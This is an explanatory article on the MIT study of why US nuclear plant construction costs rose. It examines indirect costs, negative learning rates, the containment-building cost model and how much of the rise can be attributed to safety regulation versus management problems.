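# The MIT study of nuclear construction costs as evidence that regulation slows technology

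## The study and the rise in nuclear construction costs

In November 2020 the energy journal *Joule* published *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, a study of why nuclear power plants in the United States became so expensive to build. Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney, Jacopo Buongiorno and Jessika Trancik did the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Buongiorno is a nuclear engineer. Trancik, who supervised the research, studies how the costs of technologies change. She, Kavlak and McNerney had earlier analysed why solar panels became cheap, and the 2020 study used similar methods to analyse why nuclear construction costs rose.

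Much of the paper concerns steel, concrete and engineering hours, but it has found readers in progress studies, a movement of writers and institutes that studies what speeds up or slows down technological and economic progress. The movement is interested in nuclear power because it worked, spread quickly and then stalled. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, both use the study to explain the cost rise of the 1970s and 1980s. The study found that 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, which Pielke links to design changes that regulators ordered during construction.

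People often extend the argument to other technologies, lately to artificial intelligence. The extended argument depends on the claims that safety rules raised the cost of reactors, that this cost stopped utilities from building them, and that safety rules would affect AI in the same way. The MIT study provides direct evidence only about the first claim.

### The build-out and the halt

Commercial nuclear power in the United States dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. Utilities rushed to order reactors in 1966 and 1967 and again in the early 1970s.

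The reactors grew quickly in size as well as number, which undermined the AEC's safety reasoning. Engineers had counted on the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor, to hold radioactive material in even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that containment might fail if the emergency cooling did, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator. Safety now depended on cooling systems that had undergone little testing. In experiments on a nine-inch model core in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed considerably from a real reactor, but the AEC damaged its credibility by trying to keep the results from the public.

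By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975, according to the NRC's *Our History*.

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the core melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. In response to the accident, the NRC tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning, and expanded a new inspection programme until at least two resident inspectors worked at every plant.

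Many scholars give more weight to developments in the late 1960s and early 1970s than to the accident in explaining the industry's decline, as *Uranium Triangle* (2022) notes. Popular accounts date the decline from the accident, but cancellations already outnumbered new orders in 1975 and 1976. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* lists a fall in the growth of US energy consumption, from 7% a year to 1% or 2%, among the events that led utilities to cancel about 120 reactors. New orders then stopped for decades.

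Since 2000, companies have completed only three reactors in the United States and cancelled plans for more than 30, according to MIT's *Are nuclear power plants too expensive to build?* (2026). Two of the three are Units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. Construction there began in 2009, and the units were expected to cost $14 billion and be finished in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 entered service in July 2023 and Unit 4 the following spring, at a total cost of more than $30 billion, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). The Associated Press, in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, put the owners' cost at $31 billion, and the total at nearly $35 billion including the $3.7 billion that the original contractor, Westinghouse, paid to leave the project. MIT puts the cost at around $15,000 per kilowatt of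 capacity, compared with less than $2,000 for most plants built in the 1970s, after adjustment for inflation. Eash-Gates and colleagues wrote before Vogtle was finished, when its estimated cost was $25 billion. The only other new project of the period, VC Summer in South Carolina, had by then been abandoned after $9 billion was spent.

### What the cost figures measure

Analysts compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, usually given per kilowatt of capacity. They leave out interest paid during construction because it builds up over the years and depends on rates that have little to do with how much concrete a plant needs. Overnight cost has two parts. Direct cost covers the materials, equipment and labour for the physical plant. Indirect cost, or soft cost, covers engineering, supervision, administration, temporary facilities and other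 support for construction.

The study leaves out interest, which Eash-Gates and colleagues put at about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s. But a 1986 report by the U.S. Energy Information Administration, *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, gives a good reason to concentrate on the other costs. In constant 1982 dollars, where inflation offsets much of the interest, total cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Roughly three quarters of that increase was in overnight cost, which excludes interest, so cheaper loans could not have prevented it.

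Much of the study's analysis is about cost escalation, although its title uses the words "cost overrun." Cost escalation is a rise in cost from earlier plants to later ones, while a cost overrun is the amount by which one plant's final cost exceeds its own estimate. An industry could have overruns without escalation if every plant cost the same but every estimate was too low, or escalation without overruns if the estimates kept up with rising costs. The 1986 report's figures for 75 reactors show that American utilities had both.

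| Construction began | Reactors | First estimate | Final cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 169% |

*Average overnight cost per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. Eight reactors in the last two rows were still only about 90% complete, so their final costs are estimates.*

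The final cost per kilowatt nearly quadrupled in eight years, which is escalation. The amount by which the final cost exceeds the first estimate in each row is an overrun. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite this report for an average overrun of 241% among plants begun after 1970. For the 38 reactors in the last four rows, the first estimates average $568 and the final costs average $1,937, so an overrun of 241% means that a plant cost about 3.4 times its estimate.

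The table also suggests that utilities' forecasts lagged behind rising costs. Utilities that broke ground in 1974 and 1975 expected to pay $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what plants begun in 1966 and 1967 had ended up costing. Utilities raised their estimates during construction, but the Energy Information Administration found that the estimates were still too low, on average, when the plants were 90% complete.

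### Costs that rose with experience

In many industries the cost of a product falls as producers make more of it. The usual summary of this pattern is the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of total capacity built. It comes from fitting a curve to the data in which cost C depends on cumulative capacity x:

C ∝ x^(−b)  and  LR = 100 (1 − 2^(−b))

Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.152, that factor is 0.90, so cost falls by 10% and the learning rate is 10%. If b is negative, the factor is greater than one and the learning rate is negative.

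Eash-Gates and colleagues fitted this curve to the overnight costs of 107 US nuclear plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%. Under the formula, 2^(−b) = 2.15, so b is about −1.10. Cost per kilowatt therefore rose by a factor of 2.15 each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Over three doublings, cost would rise about tenfold.

Earlier researchers had shown that average costs rose steeply. But if utilities kept moving on to new and more elaborate reactors, the average could rise even while each model became cheaper with repetition. Forecasters made a similar assumption when they distinguished a first-of-a-kind plant, which bears the extra cost of a new design, from an nth-of-a-kind plant, whose design has been built before. Until this study, nobody had checked the distinction against the record of each major US design.

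The MIT study examined costs across successive plants for the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed in the United States. It used that threshold because an international group that writes cost guidelines for new reactors expects savings to begin there. Costs rose for all four designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

Published forecasts assume instead that costs fall as more reactors are built. The same guidelines predict a 6% fall in total cost with every doubling of capacity beyond 8 gigawatts, so three doublings would cut costs by about 17%. Other published rates range from 1% to 10%, with the highest for small reactors that factories would make in series. The emissions scenarios behind United Nations climate modelling use rates of 1% to 7%. NLR's *Nuclear* (2025), a US national laboratory's cost projections for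 energy planners, came out after the study and still uses rates of 8% for large reactors and 9.5% for small ones, which are averages of historical data and engineering projections.

The learning rate of −115% describes a correlation and does not show what caused costs to rise. Regulation, wages, plant size and public opinion were all changing while capacity grew. In 1986, the Energy Information Administration tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of industry experience but could not, because both had risen so steadily with time. The negative rate means that other factors outweighed whatever builders learned, not that practice made them worse.

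Some builders appear to have learned from experience. In the same 1986 analysis, utilities that managed construction themselves had overnight costs about 35% lower than those that hired outside managers, and their costs fell relative to the others' as they gained experience. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that costs were 7% lower for each doubling of the number of plants a given architect-engineering firm had built. That is close to the rate forecasters assume, but it applies to learning within a firm after controlling for other influences on cost, and the saving did not show up in what utilities paid.

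Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that plants sharing a reactor model were not identical, and that differences in the rest of the plant may have contributed to the rise in costs. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about exact copies, which American utilities seldom built. It is also little help in judging whether a utility in a given year would have done better with an old design or a new one. The study showed that later plants of a design cost more than earlier plants of the same design. A photo caption in MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* overstated this, claiming that plants based on existing designs cost more than plants based on new ones. The study also cites work by Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel, who found that standardisation lowered costs in both the United States and France. Both results can be true, because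 repeating a design may save money compared with starting afresh even while nuclear construction costs rise overall.

### The authors' conclusion

Eash-Gates and colleagues conclude that nuclear construction needs "a new approach to engineering design", as their study's title puts it. They argue that costs exceeded forecasts because engineering models focused on the reactor hardware and underestimated how labour productivity and safety regulation would affect costs. They want designers to anticipate those pressures and choose plants that can withstand them, with less steel and concrete and more automated construction. Using a cost model of the containment building, they estimate that automation or stronger materials could each cut its 2017 cost by roughly a third, though neither would bring it back to the 1976 level.

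The authors treat regulation as one of the conditions that a good design should be able to handle. Trancik told MIT News that the main lesson is that "we need to be rethinking our approach to engineering design", and gave a changed safety rule and an awkward site as examples of what can force a late and costly redesign. The authors do not recommend loosening the rules, but they did not calculate what looser rules would save, so their paper is not evidence against deregulation either. They leave the question of which regulatory conditions best support learning to later research. Buongiorno still held a similar view in 2026, when he told MIT's climate programme that the real issues for new American reactors were financing, the supply chain and companies' ability to execute projects.

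## How the study divides the cost rise among causes

Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the cost rise on two scales. They used accounting data to find which parts of a whole plant's budget grew between 1976 and 1987, and found that indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. They then built an engineering model of a single structure, the containment building, to estimate why it cost more in 2017 than in 1976. On-site safety work accounted for about 30% of the increase in the building's direct cost. That direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The 72% and 30% figures are easy to confuse, but they cover different costs and periods.

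### Accounts for a whole plant

The plant data come from the Energy Economic Data Base, a series of reports that the US Department of Energy commissioned to estimate the cost of a standard plant item by item. The study uses its figures for a plant with a Westinghouse four-loop reactor, a common American design. They fill 61 accounts, some for physical components such as the turbine and others for services such as engineering. Each account's share of the cost rise is its own increase divided by the increase for the whole plant:

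share of account i = (cost of i in 1987 − cost of i in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

Most accounts grew, and the few that shrank did so only slightly. The four largest increases were all in indirect costs. Home-office engineering, which includes design, purchasing, cost control and scheduling, grew most, followed by on-site supervision, temporary buildings for the construction work, and payroll insurance and taxes. The reactor model stayed the same throughout, so a change of reactor cannot explain the growth.

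The accounts show what the money was spent on, but not why. For example, extra engineering hours would appear in the same account whether a new rule forced a utility to redesign its pipework or its contractor started building before the drawings were ready.

The final edition of the database, from 1988, did list reasons: the spread of safety regulations and standards, the reaction of owners and designers to them, constant design changes, rework, inflexible quality-assurance requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspections, the low morale that resulted from all of these, and builders starting work too soon after the engineering. Much of the list traces back to regulation, but it gives no amount for any item and leaves open how much of the response was necessary. Eash-Gates (2019), in *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies*, a master's thesis containing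 an earlier version of the study, calls the response of owners and designers an "overreaction", which the published paper softened to "reaction".

The study also divides the indirect costs among the physical components that caused them. If one building used 5% of the labour on site, for example, it was assigned 5% of the indirect costs that depend on site labour. Indirect costs that depend on materials, factory equipment and safety-related components were divided in the same way. By this estimate, the steam supply system, the turbine generator and the containment building caused the largest increases in indirect cost. The estimate is rough because it assumes that an hour of labour needs the same amount of supervision wherever it takes place.

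### A cost model of the containment building

The authors chose the containment building for closer study partly because it is the largest structure in the plant that must meet nuclear safety standards. It also has a simple shape, so they could take its dimensions from public drawings. They treated the foundation, walls and dome as volumes of concrete, reinforcing bar and steel plate. For each material, the direct cost per unit of generating capacity is

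cost = (V / Q) × (f p + w / v)

Here V is the volume of the structure, Q is the plant's electrical output, f is the fraction of the volume that the material fills, and p is the material's price. w is the hourly wage, and v is the material deployment rate, the volume that workers install per hour of labour. The term f p covers materials and w / v covers labour, so the labour cost doubles if crews install half as much per hour.

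When several variables change at once, there is no obvious way to divide the result among them. Suppose the labour for a task costs $100, and wages rise by 20% while productivity falls by 40%. The cost is multiplied by 1.2 / 0.6, so it doubles to $200. If the wage rise is counted first, it adds $20 and the fall in productivity adds $80. If the fall in productivity is counted first, it adds about $67 and the wage rise adds about $33.

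The authors avoided choosing an order by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.2 is 0.182 and the logarithm of 1 / 0.6 is 0.511. Together they make 0.693, the logarithm of 2. Wages therefore account for 0.182 / 0.693 of the increase, or about $26, and productivity for the other $74. For a cost that rises from C₁ to C₂, the general formula for the contribution of a variable r is

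contribution of r = [(C₂ − C₁) / ln(C₂ / C₁)] × ln(r₂ / r₁)

with the sign reversed for a variable such as productivity, which lowers the cost as it rises. The authors applied this to each part of the building's cost and added up the results. The method divides the increase completely among the variables in the model, but it does not explain why any of them changed.

### The fall in productivity

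The dimensions of the containment building stayed the same between 1976 and 1987. The building became more expensive mainly because productivity fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete. The slowdown in steelwork added more to the cost than the slowdown in concrete work because steelworkers earned higher wages.

Construction in general also became less productive. According to the study, its productivity fell by about 14% over the whole period, while productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. This timing suggests that the response to the accident mattered, but it does not show how much of the drop was due to inspectors' work and how much to redesign, delay or confusion on site.

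Interviews with workers from the period also point to management problems. Craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, had to work in overcrowded areas, or got in the way of crews from other trades. Regulators may have contributed to some of this, for instance when a changed requirement disrupted the schedule, but tools are usually missing because of poor planning.

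The MIT study also compared actual productivity with the rates in the nuclear industry's guidelines for estimating costs. After Three Mile Island, crews installed steel and concrete two to three times more slowly than the guidelines assume. At the more recent Vogtle and VC Summer projects, crews needed eight to thirteen times as many hours of labour for concrete as the guidelines allow, and three to four times as many for steel.

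Eash-Gates's thesis uses figures of just under 5 hours of labour to place a cubic metre of concrete in 1976, about 9 in 1987 and about 53 in 2017. These are averages over many tasks, a limitation that the published study acknowledges, and the tasks had changed. At the recent projects, builders made the outer concrete building from prefabricated modules, in which two steel plates enclose the concrete. Workers had to weld the modules together and fit pipes and cables as well as place the concrete. Some of the extra hours may therefore come from the new way of building rather than from slower crews.

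### A thicker steel shell

About 80% of the increase in the containment building's direct cost came after 1987, during the period when Westinghouse introduced a new design, the AP1000. Older plants had a thin steel liner against the inside of a concrete wall, and the two resisted loads together. The AP1000 uses passive cooling, which relies on natural forces so that operators have less to do in an emergency. Westinghouse separated the steel from the concrete so that air could flow between them and carry heat away. Because the steel then had to stand on its own, its thickness increased from 9.5 to 44.5 millimetres.

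Eash-Gates and colleagues found that this change in thickness contributed the most to the later cost increase, at 70%. But the new shell also let builders use cheaper steel and, according to their data, install it faster. Running the thesis's inputs through its cost model shows how these changes combined.

| Part of the direct cost | 1976 | 1987 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel shell, materials and labour | $31 | $35 | $29 |
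| Reinforcing bar, materials and labour | $19 | $27 | $45 |
| Concrete, labour | $2 | $4 | $32 |
| Concrete, materials | $2 | $2 | $3 |
| Whole building | $54 | $67 | $110 |

*2017 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. The last row gives the thesis's own totals, from which the sums of the parts differ by a dollar or so.*

The steel shell cost less in 2017 than in 1987, even though it contained nearly four times as much steel. The labour for placing concrete cost about seven times as much and made up nearly two thirds of the whole increase. The dimensions in the thesis imply that the building needed slightly less concrete than before, so the amount of concrete does not explain the rise in labour cost.

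The saving on the shell is uncertain, however. The thesis gives the shell a 2017 deployment rate six times its 1987 rate. It gives reinforcing bar exactly the same 2017 rate, although crews in 1987 installed reinforcing bar about seven times as fast as the shell. The matching figures suggest that the thesis used a single average for steelwork for both tasks. If workers installed the shell at the 1987 rate, it would have cost about $94 per kilowatt instead of $29, and the redesign would look far more expensive.

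### From variables to human causes

The study next tried to connect changes in variables such as thickness and productivity with the activities behind them, which it sorted into four categories. Research and development, or R&D, covers changes that require long off-site work, such as redesigning the shell. "Process interference, safety" covers work slowed by on-site inspectors and other safety staff. "Worsening despite doing" covers declines in construction performance that no safety rule directly required, such as those caused by low morale. A residual category covers changes from outside the industry, such as rising wages.

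Some variables fit into one category. The thickness of the shell belongs under R&D because Westinghouse's patents and papers show years of work on the new design. The fall in productivity between 1976 and 1987 was harder to place, and the MIT study divided it among three categories. It counted part as R&D because companies had to develop quality-assurance programmes to meet increasingly specific NRC standards, and part as safety interference because the NRC had begun to station inspectors at plants. It counted the rest as worsening despite doing, citing a survey at six plants that attributed 27% of unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

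This is evidence that all three causes were present, but it does not measure how much each contributed, so Eash-Gates's thesis divides each effect equally among the causes assigned to it. For 1976 to 1987, it attributes a third of the productivity decline to each of the three categories. For 1987 to 2017, it attributes half of the slowdown in installing concrete and reinforcing bar to safety interference and half to worsening despite doing. Those two categories therefore receive equal amounts in both periods, regardless of how much time inspectors actually took up.

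In the published study, safety interference and worsening despite doing together account for roughly 70% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017, and R&D for roughly 30%. If the study kept the thesis's rule, safety interference would account for half of the 70%, or about 35%, which is consistent with the published figures of "approximately 30%" in the results and "approximately one third" in the discussion. The share depends heavily on the rule, since assigning safety interference a quarter of the 70% would make its share about 18%, and three quarters would make it about 53%. The thesis tests how sensitive its model is to wages, prices and deployment rates, but it does not test other ways of dividing the productivity decline.

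The share of the increase attributed to safety also depends on how R&D is categorized. The thesis split R&D into work to improve technical performance, work to meet safety goals by whatever means a company chose, and work to meet detailed safety rules, such as adding steel after an NRC review of aircraft impacts. With both kinds of safety R&D included, safety-related causes account for 54% of the increase over the whole period, 88% for 1976 to 1987, and 45% after 1987. The published study combined the three kinds because, according to the paper, R&D usually serves several purposes and is hard to divide into safety and non-safety parts.

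The change affected the main finding. The thesis attributes roughly half of the increase to "prescriptive safety requirements", while the published paper associates about a third with them, although the two versions use very similar models. The published 30% leaves out any indirect effect of regulation on morale or scheduling, as well as the quality-assurance programmes that NRC rules prompted, which fall under R&D. The figure could still be too high, because dividing the blame for slow work equally may have assigned too much of it to inspectors.

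### Thickness or productivity

R&D accounts for only about 30% of the increase, even though thicker steel, which belongs to R&D, dominated the period in which most of the increase occurred. The thesis explains that R&D's share also counts the savings from the cheaper steel and faster installation that came with the new shell, which cancel most of the cost of the extra thickness. The thesis attributes the faster steelwork to the redesign but none of the slower concrete work, even though the new modules changed how crews built with concrete.

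How these savings are counted also affects which cause appears most important. According to a summary published with the article, containment costs more than doubled "primarily due to declining on-site labor productivity". That agrees with the division into human causes, where the slower concrete work counts in full and the faster steelwork offsets the cost of the redesign. But the thesis also ranks the variables by type. In that ranking, the thickness of the structures comes first and deployment rates second, because the faster steelwork offsets the slower concrete work. The published study gives both results without fully reconciling them. "Declining productivity" describes the period before 1987 well. For the later period, it fits the work on concrete and reinforcing bar, but the study's own data show that it does not fit the work on the steel shell.

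### Adding indirect costs

These results cover only direct costs, but most of the increase for a whole plant came from indirect costs. The authors left indirect costs out of the main containment analysis because they had no final figures for Vogtle, which was unfinished. The thesis tests adding them to the model, using the ratio of indirect to direct labour, which was 2.29 in 1987. For 2017, it tries both the same ratio and a much lower one, 0.99, from a planning report for Vogtle.

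With indirect costs included, the containment building cost $77 per kilowatt in 1976, $167 in 1987 and between $198 and $306 in 2017. Including these costs places much more of the increase in the earlier period. The share for all safety-related causes is 65% with the higher ratio and −3% with the lower one. The share can be negative because the lower ratio represents a large saving on support staff, and the equal-division rule assigns three quarters of that saving to safety-related categories. The combined share of safety interference and detailed safety rules varies less, from 35% to 41%, but it also depends on that rule.

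The study therefore does not estimate how much of the 72% came from regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues propose extending the containment model to the whole plant, and breaking down costs such as home-office engineering to find out how much came from design revisions.

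## Whether regulation was the main cause

The 30% that Eash-Gates and colleagues assigned to on-site safety work covers only the direct cost of the containment building, a small part of a plant's total cost. Some writers who cite the figure have applied it more broadly.

### How the figures change in retelling

In IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), Brian Potter writes that the study attributes at least 30% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 to regulation. The study's figure is approximately 30%, and it covers one building between 1976 and 2017. The difference in dates matters because most of the rise in that building's direct cost came after 1987, outside Potter's period.

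Pielke cites the other well-known figure, the 72% of the cost rise that came from indirect costs, and lists "regulatory reviews" among those costs. The study does not include such reviews among the largest items it names. Pielke's wording resembles a passage in Forsyth and colleagues, who put the 72% next to a quotation attributing most of the increase in capital cost to "accountability type requirements". The quotation seems to come from the government's cost database. If so, the engineers who compiled the data attributed most of the increase to oversight, but this was their judgement, not something the MIT researchers measured.

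### Why regulation's share could be larger or smaller

The 30% figure may be too low, partly because the study starts in 1976, when regulation had already grown a great deal. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to figures from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that Potter quotes. Potter also cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant cost to new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. Much of that increase would already be included in the MIT study's 1976 baseline costs.

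Rules also had effects that the study places in other categories, such as research and development. The *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program*, a government document from 1988, also lists "prudency reviews" among the reasons for the cost rise. In these reviews, state officials judged whether a utility had spent its money wisely. They were a form of regulation unrelated to reactor safety.

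The study also leaves out interest, because it uses overnight costs. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, argue that there is no economic basis for comparing reactors without interest. If a new rule delays a plant by a year, the owner pays another year's interest, which overnight costs exclude. A late delivery from a supplier can also add interest, so including it would raise the measured cost of both regulation and poor management.

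The 30% figure may also be too high, or may not apply to other parts of a plant. It depends on a judgement about how to divide the fall in productivity among its causes, and safety work may have slowed construction less in buildings that were not as heavily regulated.

Workers' own accounts point to ordinary problems on site. According to IFP, nuclear craft workers in a 1980 study reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Eleven hours is about 27% of a 40-hour week. The MIT study also gives 27% for missing materials and tools, but as a share of unproductive time. If both figures come from the same survey, 27% is the share of all working time, and missing materials and tools took up more than a third of the unproductive time.

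Regulation may still have caused some of the shortages. According to Potter, nuclear-grade parts require so much documentation and testing that many firms do not make them, which leaves builders with fewer suppliers.

### Plants under construction during the accident

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, is the most widely cited evidence that regulation was the main cause. It gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Nordhaus returned to the American results in 2024 in *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power. Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had median costs 2.8 times those of reactors completed before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

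After the accident, the NRC issued hundreds of new requirements on matters such as containment, fire protection and backup cooling. It applied many of them to plants already running or half-built, a practice called backfitting. Potter explains that this costs much more than changing a drawing. If a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, an engineer can easily allow for it in advance. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce it, or engineers may have to reroute the whole piping system while other crews wait, on a site that could employ 5,000 construction workers. Because nobody knew what the final job would involve, contractors often worked under cost-plus contracts, which paid their expenses plus a profit and gave them little reason to economise.

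Backfitting probably accounts for a good part of the 2.8, but not all. Costs were already climbing before the 1979 accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* reports that construction costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Plants still unfinished in 1979 had generally started later, so they would probably have cost more anyway.

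Slow projects were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened. Some were slow because of bad management, which would make the later group look expensive even without new rules. Projects could differ a lot. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the accident, but its builders finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Pielke nevertheless attributes the full 2.8 to the NRC's changes.

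Nordhaus responds to the point about timing by arguing that regulation had also increased sharply before the accident. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to apply a new environmental law thoroughly when it licensed reactors. Licensing stopped for about two years while the commission rewrote its rules. Nordhaus finds that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more.

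The timing fits, but the increase is much smaller than the 190% rise among plants finished before 1979. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one comes from comparing averages and the other from following a trend. Even so, the court decision seems to explain only a modest part of the early rise. Nordhaus points to other new rules from the same years, including requirements for emergency cooling, and accepts that wages, material prices and a lack of standard designs also contributed.

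Koomey and colleagues agree that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but they dispute how much of the industry's decline to blame on it. They note that utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident. The timing of the cancellations is evidence about why utilities stopped building, a decision that also depended on demand for electricity, but it does not show what made the plants expensive.

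### The aircraft-impact rule and Vogtle

A more recent example is the NRC's requirement, introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that new reactors withstand an aircraft impact. In 2009 this requirement forced Westinghouse to change the AP1000's containment building, seven years after the company applied for approval of the design. Potter writes that builders had to make the change at Vogtle and VC Summer while the projects were already in progress.

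In 2012, workers at Vogtle had not yet poured any nuclear-grade concrete, according to Forsyth and colleagues. The new rule therefore made engineers redraw the building, but crews did not have to tear down finished walls as they sometimes did in the 1970s. Delays in design and approval can still be expensive, and by 2012 Vogtle's owners and contractors were in an $800 million dispute over late regulatory approvals.

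The rule also has a lasting effect on the building's cost. When Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled possible savings, reducing the reinforcing steel in the concrete saved more than any other design change. But the walls have to withstand an aircraft impact, which limits how much steel designers can remove.

Much of what went wrong at Vogtle had little to do with this rule. In a 2024 report summarised by Pielke, the Department of Energy blamed poor engineering preparation before construction, late and incomplete modules, inexperienced workers, and components that failed between 40% and 80% of their tests and needed rework. Those are mostly failures of planning and workmanship, although strict tests also make failures more frequent.

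Regulation and management also made each other's problems worse. Westinghouse had packed the AP1000's equipment so tightly that workers could not install some of it as drawn, according to IFP. Under the licensing system of the 1970s, utilities could begin building before they had a complete design. Regulators replaced that system in the 1990s with a single licence for a finished design, partly to prevent changes during construction. But at Vogtle, builders who found a mistake in an approved drawing needed several more approvals to correct it. The resulting delay could reasonably be attributed to either Westinghouse or the NRC.

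### Plants built under the same rules

One way to separate the effects of management from those of regulation is to compare plants that faced the same rules. Forsyth and colleagues compared two cost models from the government database, both for a reactor of the same size entering service in 1987. One model represents typical American projects and the other a small group at the cheap end of the range. The typical plant cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build, while the cheaper one cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. National safety rules alone cannot explain the 74% difference in cost.

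The paper then divides the extra cost, including interest, among the parties that caused it. Design and management teams account for 40.6%, construction subcontractors for 26.1%, the regulator for 22.2% and equipment suppliers for 11.2%. These figures come from a deliberately simplified scenario. The model first estimates how much rework came from incompetent engineers and builders, then attributes the rest to incomplete designs. The regulator's share depends on the strong assumption that it caused all the incomplete designs, which the paper makes because the NRC often ordered design changes in that era.

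A small change in the inputs alters the result considerably. Setting the subcontractors' competence at "medium" instead of "medium-high" raises their share to 38.2%, and the paper's equations imply that the regulator's share would then fall to roughly 10%. Both versions also leave out any cost that regulation added to every plant, since the cheaper plant had to pay it too. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of how much regulation cost, although it is good evidence that management mattered.

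Management problems also affect large projects that have no nuclear regulator. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, gives average overruns of 117% for nuclear reactors, 71% for hydroelectric dams, 13% for coal, gas and similar plants, 8% for wind farms and 1% for solar facilities. Like reactors, dams are large, slow to build and different at every site, so the figures suggest that these features cause part of the overruns. A newer Boston University analysis of 662 energy projects in 83 countries also ranks nuclear power as the riskiest investment, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

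However, these overruns are measured against estimates, and they do not show why later plants cost more than earlier ones. Gilbert and colleagues mainly criticize Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus for leaving out interest and overruns when judging the cost of nuclear power, and do not argue that poor management caused the overruns.

A related explanation is that productivity has improved slowly in construction generally. Toke, in *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West*, cites the Baumol effect, in which an industry whose productivity does not improve becomes more expensive because its wages keep up with those in industries that do improve. This fits the long-term trend but not its size. Productivity fell so much faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally that something specific to nuclear plants must have caused most of the fall. Toke adds that attention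 to safety reduced productivity further, which makes regulation part of this explanation too.

### Standard designs and other countries

Another explanation is that American utilities bought too many different plants from too many firms. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, tested the effect of standardisation with data from France and the United States. Because cost and construction time may affect each other, they estimated both together and used changes in expected electricity demand to help separate the two effects.

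Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that building the same designs lowered costs by shortening construction. Experience with a reactor model reduced the cost of later plants only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs the plant around the reactor, was in charge. They also found that innovation raised construction costs, unlike in other energy technologies.

A lack of standardisation helps to explain why the United States gained so little from its experience, since dozens of utilities divided their orders among several reactor vendors and engineering firms. But it explains the increase in costs less well. Costs rose within all four of the American designs that the MIT study examined, and they also rose from one generation of French reactors to the next. Berthélemy, in *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?*, found that the underlying increase in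 France was steeper than official figures suggest, because savings from building in series had hidden some of it.

The experience of other countries is useful because the NRC had no authority there. The table shows overnight costs as Pielke reports them.

| Country | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to almost $11,000 (finished after the 1979 accident) |
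| Japan | $1,300–$2,400 (most begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–$5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
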